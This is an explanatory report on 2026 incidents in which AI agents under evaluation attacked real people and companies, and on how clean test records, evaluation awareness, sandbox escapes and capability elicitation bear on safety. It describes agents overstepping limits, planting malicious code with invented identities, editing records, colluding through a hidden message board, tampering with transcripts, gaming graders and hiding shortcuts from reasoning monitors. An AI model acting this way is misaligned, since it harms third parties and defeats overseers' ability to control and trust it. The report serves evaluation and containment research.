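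A simple change to the instructions had a much larger effect. The researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if it had good reason to think the environment was broken. It then gave up in every re-run, within four turns of discovering that its target was down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up without being told this. After making its own target unreachable, it issued a command to abort the task, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

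Explicit instructions had some effect even on Mythos 5. It stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs when the last thing it had read was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%. The reminder's effect weakened after only a few turns of the model's own work, so a sentence in the opening prompt of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end.

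### AISI's open connection

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models worked on security challenges in two simulated networks. Unlike Anthropic, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so that they could download the tools they needed and show what a capable human attacker could do. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

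In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

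No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox enforced the limits AISI had configured, but those limits allowed activity far beyond the task's scope. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his weblog that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", a blunt description that rightly holds AISI responsible for the connection. AISI acknowledged that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

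UK AISI named several causes. The agents were persistent and looked for routes the designers had not foreseen. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within its scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the open internet or manipulate people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. The evaluation had no live monitoring, and staff learned of the problem from a general security alert about unusual data leaving the network.

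These causes do not explain everything. Some agents misbehaved even though they had the information they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, in nine of 43 runs compared with one of 35. The exact ratio means little with such small numbers, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the open connection made the attacks possible but not inevitable.

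In October, AISI's alignment researchers followed this up in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They restarted the model from just before it submitted the malicious code. During a long task, an agent periodically replaces its full record with a summary and works from that. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator with no internet access then answered the model's commands. The researchers counted a run as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action.

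With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 re-runs. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The model evidently already had enough information to conclude that it should stop, but the explicit prohibition had far more effect than the 16 clarifications that implied it. This resembles the finding that Opus 4.7 responded to signs about authorisation and ignored signs about whether the situation was real.

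In both sets of re-runs, the researchers restarted the models in the middle of an attack, with the models' earlier steps still on record. The results are therefore better evidence of how reluctant a model is to change course than of how readily it would start an attack. The AISI summary also placed the prohibition among the model's own notes, whereas an operator would normally put it in the prompt, where the model might have been more likely to follow it.

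Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and compiled fifteen types that they considered clearly invalid. One common type cited a file in the project for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Some of the others were circular, such as the argument that the exercise must be solvable and the only open route led through the maintainer, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

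Every invalid argument pointed towards a simulation, the conclusion that allowed the model to carry on, whereas honest confusion should produce errors in both directions. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", which means much the same as Anthropic's term "biased reasoning". They suspect that training favours models whose conclusions help them to finish tasks, but they had no access to the details of that training and describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

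The problem extended beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in conditions where they said, if asked, that it would harm a real person. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it often suspected that its alignment was being tested, which makes its restraint harder to interpret. Several models also carried out similar attacks in new simulations with other targets.

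Anthropic accepted a share of the blame for the AISI incident, saying that failures in both security controls and model behaviour had contributed to it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without needing to persuade themselves that nothing was real. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the agents' conduct between 7 and 13 July.

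OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, each meant to work in isolation. Many had unintentionally received impossible tasks. Some of these agents looked for a way to cheat and found they could leave each other messages through a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly, so they spent much of their joint effort making their cheating look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

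According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical". They joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack quickly took part. This is a much clearer case of misbehaviour than the Anthropic incidents, because the agents at OpenAI went ahead after recognising that they did not have permission, whereas Opus 4.7 wrongly thought that it did.

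At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data also showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which an agent successfully made a command appear to be something else. Greenblatt (2026) adds in his own summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their target was the automatic scorer, which is somewhat reassuring, but a person who later relied on a falsified transcript would still be misled.

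The breach was also a containment failure. OpenAI's agents faced a real barrier and, as Anthropic pointed out in July, found a previously unknown flaw in it. The separation between agents also failed, because a service they all needed let them communicate. It is difficult to judge from the investigation how good these barriers were by ordinary standards. The investigation's agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the compromise and anything that happened after 13 July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

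### How much isolation would have prevented

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This is almost certainly right, since a model that cannot reach the internet cannot attack anyone on it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Both statements can be true because the incidents differed. Anthropic's models met no barrier, so a working one would have been a large improvement. OpenAI's agents got through the barrier they faced, and hundreds of cooperating agents trying to get out will keep looking for new flaws after engineers fix the last one.

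AISI's case falls in between. Limiting the connection to the downloads the agents needed would have kept most of them away from strangers. But a site that offers useful tools may also let an agent post messages and contact people, so engineers would have had to restrict both which sites the agents could visit and what they could do there. Cutting the connection completely would have been safer but would have made the test less realistic.

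Isolation would not have fixed the misbehaviour. Mythos 5 would still have dismissed evidence that it was causing harm, Opus 4.7 would still have assumed it had permission, and OpenAI's agents would still have tried to cheat. In Anthropic's exercises, the model might have searched for hours without finding the flag, which would have looked like an ordinary failure. The open connection made the underlying disposition visible. This doesn't justify leaving connections open, but fixing a sandbox can remove the evidence that the model also needs fixing.

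Thoroughness and a false assurance led the models to real systems, but recklessness caused most of the damage once they were there. In Opus 4.7's position, an equally persistent agent that took ordinary care would also have looked beyond the failed target, found the real company and perhaps loaded a few public pages. It would then have asked whether anyone had authorised an attack, and stopped. The bulk download and the deletion came after Opus 4.7 had recognised the site as real. In Mythos 5's position, a careful agent would have checked whether the repository was real before publishing anything there.

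That division holds only if the harm comes late enough for a careful agent to prevent it. Machines began installing Mythos 5's package soon after it went online, with no further action from the model. If the evidence that the repository was real had been better disguised, a careful agent could reasonably have believed it was a simulation and would have done the same harm with a single act. A compliant system could therefore cause harm just by doing its task thoroughly, although Mythos 5 is not an example of this.

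Taken literally, the definition of compliance covers even Anthropic's seven runs. The models pursued the flag as instructed and broke no stated limit on where to search, but only because the prompts stated none. But compliance also requires a clean record across every test so far, and Anthropic had seen biased or reckless behaviour in its models before. At AISI, using false identities to wear down a stranger went well beyond thoroughness, and the agents at OpenAI knew they were outside their scope.

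The early version of Opus 4.6 comes closest to the purely compliant description. It never questioned whether it had authorisation, and its reasoning mentioned that a target might be unrelated to the exercise only about 1% of the time, so it wasn't careful. But it tried to end the task as soon as it realised the task had become impossible, before it had reached anyone outside. The command failed, and if it had worked, there would have been no incident. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

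## What does a clean record under provocation show?

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, behaviour tests had given little hint of the conduct that came to light that summer. In the system card, Anthropic rated the model's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. Mythos 5's record was good but not spotless, as a compliant system's would be. How much a spotless record proves depends on how many tests the evaluators ran, which situations the tests covered, and whether the model knew it was being tested.

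### The arithmetic of zero failures

Suppose a model has a fixed probability *p* of misbehaving in each test, and the tests are independent. It behaves well in one test with probability 1 − *p*, and in all of *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty:

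(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

With 300 clean tests, the bound is 1%. The true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot distinguish those cases from a rate of nearly 1%. At 1%, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean tests.

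Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered programs whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. Suppose someone with no prior opinion of a program sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. A common requirement for aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine.

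The same formula gives an AI model with 300 clean runs an even chance of completing the next 300 without misbehaving, and about one chance in 3,300 of completing a million. These estimates are pessimistic, because evaluators usually know something about a model before they test it. But Littlewood and Strigini found that a short test adds little to the tester's prior beliefs. Someone who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must practically believe in the million hours before testing starts.

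A developer's good history is not enough evidence either. If a method has produced *n* good products in *n* attempts, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will be good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company whose last eight models all behaved well would still have a one in ten chance of a bad ninth. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. They also noted that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, and that only a long further run without failure can show that it hasn't. Developers retrain their models often, so some of the clean results they cite may come from an earlier version.

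The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent, which is rarely true. Suppose that 300 runs consist of ten situations repeated 30 times each, and that the model always reacts to the same situation in the same way. The runs then provide only ten independent tests, so the upper bound on the share of similar situations in which the model would misbehave is about 26%.

The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If graders catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Anthropic already had the records of its four incidents, but staff found the incidents only when they searched in July and August.

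### One run in 69 million, or four in five

The bound covers only situations like those in the tests, however large *n* is. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. Test results can predict failures in use only if the tests are a representative sample of that use.

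Provocation tests are deliberately unrepresentative, since most ordinary tasks contain no temptation. A clean record on them does not necessarily show that a model will behave well on ordinary tasks. Engineers often infer that a structure is safe under normal stress because it was built to withstand more, but Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 why this seldom works for software. The inference requires a known kind of stress and a system that responds to it smoothly, whereas programs tend to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events. AI models are different from the programs of 1993, but there is no obvious scale on which an evaluator could rank an offer of stolen credentials against an impossible task, so a model that behaves well in one of these tests may still misbehave in the other.

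Anthropic's wider search for incidents shows how much the choice of situations matters. The search covered 481 million transcripts from hacking tests, many other evaluations and a large amount of training. Anthropic scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. It found no runs of that severity beyond the seven already known, which amount to about one in 69 million transcripts.

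This figure does not measure how inclined the models were to cause harm. Most of the transcripts probably gave them no chance to reach a real outside system, so those runs would have been harmless whatever the models were inclined to do. The search also looked for serious incidents involving the real internet, so it would not have counted an attack that a working sandbox stopped. In July, Anthropic searched only the 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found six bad ones, or about one in 23,500. The September rate was about 3,000 times lower because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, nearly all of which had little to do with the problem.

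The rates were much higher in situations that did offer both the motive and the opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic also simulated its own incidents on a realistic imitation of the internet, giving the model a misconfigured capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Of Mythos 5's 150 runs, 82% met this definition.

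The figures of one in 69 million and 82% can both be accurate. Suppose a trap of this kind appears in one of every 100,000 runs, and the model does severe harm in 80% of those runs. The overall rate of severe harm is then eight in a million. An evaluator who samples 300 ordinary runs has only a 0.3% chance of encountering the trap, and will almost certainly report a clean record.

The 82% is no better as a forecast of ordinary use. The AI auditor that ran the re-enactment tried to bring out bad behaviour, so Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would give. The company also does not know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear authorisation. Forecasting harm requires knowing how often each kind of situation occurs and how often the model misbehaves in it, and the re-enactment gives only a rough estimate of the second.

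Anthropic built two more sets of tests at the same time. One gave models ordinary coding tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. The other was a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face. The results for five of the models were as follows.

| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag re-enactment | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks | Attack in the Hugging Face copy |
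|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 had a clean record in the sandbox tests but did severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. In the Hugging Face copy, all five models had clean records, even Mythos 5, so someone who saw only those results would have thought them equally safe.

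The zeros in that column are informative because the test could catch a bad model. Anthropic also ran it on a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking (earning credit from a grader without doing the task as intended). That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Without such a comparison, evaluators cannot tell whether a model passed because it behaved well or because the test would not have provoked any model.

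### Clean records at AISI and Google

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from April 2026, provides the closest thing to a clean record for several advanced models. It covers Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In 297 simulated scenarios, each model worked alone as a research agent inside an AI company. The scenarios varied the purpose and method of the research, and whether it would threaten the model's continued operation. Some models therefore had a possible motive for sabotage, as well as the opportunity to carry it out through their work.

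AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by any of the four models. Its automated graders flagged a few cases, but human reviewers attributed these to grading errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused the work, which makes their results more informative, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged the task if it had taken it on. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports frequent refusals in AISI's earlier round of tests.

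If each scenario counts as one independent test, the upper bound is 3/297, or about 1%. But many of the scenarios shared features, so the effective number of tests was probably smaller.

In a second test of the same models, AISI used another model to write realistic records of an agent beginning to sabotage its research, cut them off at various points, and had each tested model carry on from there. A well-behaved model would point out the problem and correct it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning didn't match its output to the user in 65% of cases. For example, it reasoned about sabotage and then presented the work as benign. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5 to 8%, and AISI does not know the cause.

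Few models will take over another agent's half-finished sabotage, so this is less direct evidence about ordinary research than the spontaneous tests. But it shows that three models with the same clean record could behave badly when the starting conditions changed, and did so at different rates.

Opus 4.7 had the best results of the four, with no sabotage in either test. It was also the model that attacked a real company in Anthropic's misconfigured exercise. These results are consistent because AISI tested whether the model would undermine safety research, while the exercise depended on whether it would check its authorisation before attacking a website. Mythos Preview's record did not extend to hacking tests either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's cyber evaluations, Mythos Preview recognised the rules, then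 made exceptions for itself and treated those exceptions as acceptable.

Google published a similar result in October 2026 for its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading. The tests are good evidence against a strong, general inclination to disable monitors, but weaker evidence about cheating, which a model can do without interfering with any monitor.

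Dragan and Popa also describe a training run in which Google unintentionally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who looked for misbehaviour mainly in the written reasoning would have seen the record improve, partly because the model mentioned a smaller share of its shortcuts.

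### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It makes a clean record weaker evidence because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. AISI found that all four models in its sabotage study could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked to. AISI could not rule out that the models also considered this unprompted and acted differently as a result, though the finding does not prove that they did either.

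Evaluators also can't tell whether a model suspects a test just by reading what it writes. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural testing without writing this in its reasoning. Researchers detected the suspicion with tools that examine the model's internal activity. Verma and Tkeshelashvili add that it was most common in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy.

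In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so only the runs without suspicion provide evidence. If it suspects a test in 29% of 300 clean runs, 213 useful runs remain and the bound rises only from 1% to 1.4%. But if it suspects a test in 90% of 300 clean runs of the most important scenarios, only 30 useful runs remain and the bound is about 10%. If it suspects a test in every run, the clean record provides no bound.

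*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Gemini models usually act more safely when they recognise an evaluation, but that recognising one sometimes causes them to misbehave. For example, a model may conclude that the scenario tests its ability to deceive, and that it ought to pass. Gemini also tends to play along with scenarios it takes to be fictional, which can mean playing a misaligned AI.

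What the model suspects therefore matters. A model that thinks its behaviour is being checked has a reason to be careful, and its good conduct may not last outside the test, whereas a model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag re-enactment, the harmful runs all involved the second kind of suspicion. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. It never did severe harm after writing that both the infrastructure and the people were real.

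Anthropic and AISI draw somewhat different lessons from such runs. Anthropic is cautious about the harmful results because the environment really was a simulation. If the auditor's messages were obviously written by a machine, the model had good reason to think it was in one, and its behaviour is less worrying. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

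The incidents favour AISI's position. Mythos 5 also said its environment was simulated when it was attacking real machines, so a correct guess in the laboratory gives little reassurance about what it will do elsewhere. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this habit. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may learn to assume it is in one. A model that misbehaves when it suspects a simulation could therefore do the same in the real world by mistake. Good behaviour in a suspected test also might not carry over to the real world.

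### Better training or better guessing?

Mythos 5 had an unusually high rate of severe harm in the re-enactment, at 82%. The later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had much lower rates, 31% and 33%, but these were still higher than the rates for the older Opus 4.7 (22%) and Opus 4.6 (21%). Anthropic has reservations about using these tests for such fine comparisons, because the results depend on details of the automated auditor.

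XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. The answer determines whether the improvement will carry over to real use.

Anthropic's September assessment credits training and supports this with an experiment. Researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with a wider set of exercises in respecting limits. They scored biased reasoning in 12 stressful scenarios on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The extra exercises lowered the midway version's average score from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored about 1.7 and 1.6 on a similar evaluation. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking was the main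 cause of the attempts to leave the sandbox and that removing exploitable training environments helped, but it has not confirmed this.

The evidence for awareness comes from AISI's experiments, in which Opus 5.5 never continued the attack but often suspected a test. AISI and Anthropic studied partly different models, so both explanations could be right. Anthropic's data count against one version of the awareness explanation, that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 because they were quicker to dismiss the environment as fake. They concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and did severe harm less often even when they had concluded it. But this evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down, as Mythos Preview did. The experiment on Mythos 5 is stronger evidence that training made a difference, although the extra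 exercises might also have taught the model to recognise tests of this kind.

Newer models do not always behave better. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Opus 5 was also inconsistent when Anthropic restarted transcripts of the incidents at a critical moment and let it take the next turn. It held back every time when it took over from Mythos 5, which had committed itself to publishing its malicious package, but almost never when it took over from the internal research model, which had begun to attack its target's neighbours. The difference between the two situations is hard to dismiss, although replaying a single turn is a crude test because the model has to take over another model's work.

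### The test that Anthropic had not run

Anthropic admits that its pre-release audit "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that both had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. When a solution exists within the scope, a persistent model can eventually find it without having to choose between stopping and going outside the scope. Mixed signals also give the model more room to interpret the evidence in its own favour than an obviously real or obviously fake environment would.

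The audit had also given a faint sign of trouble, but not enough to show how serious it was. The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released, without the exercises in accepting impossible tasks, did slightly worse in the alignment evaluations than a version that had them. But it scored about as well as Mythos Preview, and the drop was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Researchers found a marked benefit from such exercises only later, when they used scenarios aimed specifically at biased reasoning. A broad audit's average score can hide a serious weakness if only a few of its scenarios test for it.

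Anthropic has since made the capture-the-flag, sandbox and Hugging Face scenarios a standard part of its pre-release testing. It is also adapting its evaluations to cover runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents. Long runs matter because Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its incident and became less likely to acknowledge possible harm as it went on, which a test ending after 50 actions could not have shown. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain, and says that designing tests that are representative of how a model is used is an open research problem.

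### What the record supports, and how to improve it

A clean record makes frequent misbehaviour unlikely in situations like those tested, and the more independent tests the model has passed, the less likely it is. If another model fails the same tests, the clean one is probably better in that respect. If an earlier version had a clean record, a failure in a later version is a sign that something has changed. When people will use a model only for a narrow set of tasks, all similar to the tests, its operators may need to know little else about its behaviour.

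For a general-purpose agent, testing new kinds of situation would be more informative than repeating the same ones. In the earlier example of ten situations with 30 runs each, another 300 runs of the same ten would leave the bound at 26%. Running 300 different situations once each would reduce it to 1%, provided that they were a fair sample of the situations the agent will meet. AISI's method of varying the motive, the task and the threat to the model is a good start. Anthropic's incidents suggest also varying factors such as whether the task is possible, how clear the authorisation is, and how long the agent has already been working.

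To reduce evaluation awareness, evaluators could make tests more realistic by building scenarios from records of real work and removing wording that gives the test away. A commenter on the Gemini post points to its finding that removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" reduced sabotage. In that case the unrealistic wording made the model look worse, but in other tests it could make a model look better. Evaluators could also use internal-activity tools to estimate in which runs the model suspected a test, and report those results separately. If the model behaves equally well whether or not it suspects a test, its clean record is more credible. But these tools can be wrong, and a perfectly realistic test of a dangerous act may be too risky to run.

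Evaluators should also keep some scenarios away from the people who train the model. A developer who knows that a model fails a test can train it until it passes, and the pass may then reflect familiarity with that scenario rather than better judgement. Running the tests on a model known to misbehave, as Anthropic did with its altered Opus 4.8, guards against tests that are too easy to pass.

Engineers can use the resulting bound to decide how strong a boundary has to be. Suppose 300 clean tests fairly represent an agent's future work, and imply that it pushes against the boundary in at most 1% of runs. A million runs could then include 10,000 pushes, and to keep the expected number of breaches at one, the boundary could let through only one push in 10,000. If the tests missed the situations that matter, this limit on the number of pushes doesn't hold. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures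 in AISI’s incident* (2026) is more cautious, and says test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That would mean planning for a push in every one of the million runs, so the boundary could let through only one in a million.

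## How do evaluators find out what a system could do at its best?

Engineers who assume that an agent will try to break out in every run need to know how skilled its attempts could be, but not how often it misbehaves. Its everyday work is a poor guide, because most tasks call for only part of its ability. A compliant system also makes no break-out attempts to study. Evaluators therefore use capability elicitation, which means deliberately trying to get the best performance a system can give, so that a test does not understate its ability.

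Suppose an agent usually spends ten minutes on a task and solves only easy security problems, but could solve much harder ones with a day and better tools. A barrier just strong enough for the ten-minute agent may fail once a user gives the agent a day, even though its inclinations haven't changed. Engineers therefore have to design barriers for the most the agent could do. Tests give only a lower limit on this, because the agent may fail only because the evaluators didn't find a way to bring out the ability.

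AISI's researchers found that elicitation methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly to other models and tasks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, introduces a checklist to make results easier to reproduce and compare. Researchers following it establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against test answers leaking into the material they use to improve the agent. They also fix glaring failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly and work through prompting techniques that might help. They report both the techniques that worked and those that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

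### Instructions and tools

The easiest method is to tell the model what to do. Evaluators can state the goal, ask the model to plan, or suggest that it break the task into steps. This reveals abilities that ordinary work doesn't require, as when a simulated user told Mythos Preview to escape its sandbox. However, the results can depend on the wording, and evaluators can't try every wording.

Evaluators can give the model better tools and scaffolding to find out what it could do as part of a well-built product. They may give it a command line, a programming environment or internet access, or have several copies criticise each other's work. This mainly takes engineering time, and evaluators must repeat some of the work for each new model. Extra tools also give the model more ways to cause harm during the test.

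A capable model can score poorly because its tools are faulty or because it refuses the task. In AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers examined 6,390 records of test runs and found refusals and faults in how agents used their tools. If a command-line tool returns only errors, a score of zero reflects the tool more than the model. A zero that follows a refusal shows only that the model was unwilling to do the task.

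### Repeated attempts

An agent that usually fails may still succeed if it can keep trying. Suppose it has a 5% chance of getting through a barrier on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 ≈ 0.92

or about 92%. An evaluator who allows one attempt has a 95% chance of seeing the barrier hold, and one who allows ten still has a 60% chance of seeing no failure.

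Published scores are hard to compare unless developers report the number of attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what developers had disclosed about their tests. One developer reported hacking results as pass@12, which counts a task as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds. For tests of whether a model could improve AI systems, it often used pass@1, which allows a single attempt. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt would score about 46% on pass@12 and 5% on pass@1.

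Real attempts are not independent, partly because a 5% average escape rate can hide large differences between sandboxes. Suppose evaluators try an agent once on each of many sandboxes, and it gets out of 5% of them. At least three explanations fit this result, and they imply very different outcomes for 50 attempts on each sandbox.

| What lies behind the 5% average | Share of sandboxes the agent leaves within 50 attempts |
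|---|---|
| Every sandbox gives it a 5% chance per attempt | 92% |
| Half give it a 10% chance per attempt, and half give it none | 50% |
| One in twenty has a flaw it always finds, and the rest have none | 5% |

Evaluators can tell these cases apart only by repeating the test on the same sandbox. Copies of one model tend to approach a problem in similar ways, so fifty copies may all try the same few ideas and get stuck at the same step.

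Earlier attempts can also make later ones more likely to succeed, in which case the 92% could be too low. In AISI's July incident, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had created, and OpenAI's agents pooled what they learned on a message board. The 92% could be too high if staff notice the first few failed attempts and close the route.

Feedback can make repeated attempts more productive. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit up to 999 answers within a single run. In half of the runs, the models learned whether each answer was right, and in the rest they learned only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. On several other benchmarks, feedback made no clear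 difference. An agent trying to leave a sandbox usually gets feedback whether or not its operators intend it, because it can see whether a connection opened.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky successes. That is sensible for comparing models, but a containment evaluator should record lucky successes too, since even a single escape may do harm.

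### Larger compute budgets

Evaluators can also let each attempt run longer. They usually measure its length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and stop the agent when it reaches a limit. For a long time, raising the limit made little difference because agents lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes.

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that newer models could now make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so evaluators using the lower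 limit would have concluded that the models couldn't do them.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rates AISI measured. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 4.6 doublings, each adding around 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens, would add another 25 points. The pattern might not continue, but an evaluator who stopped at 50 million tokens would not know whether it did.

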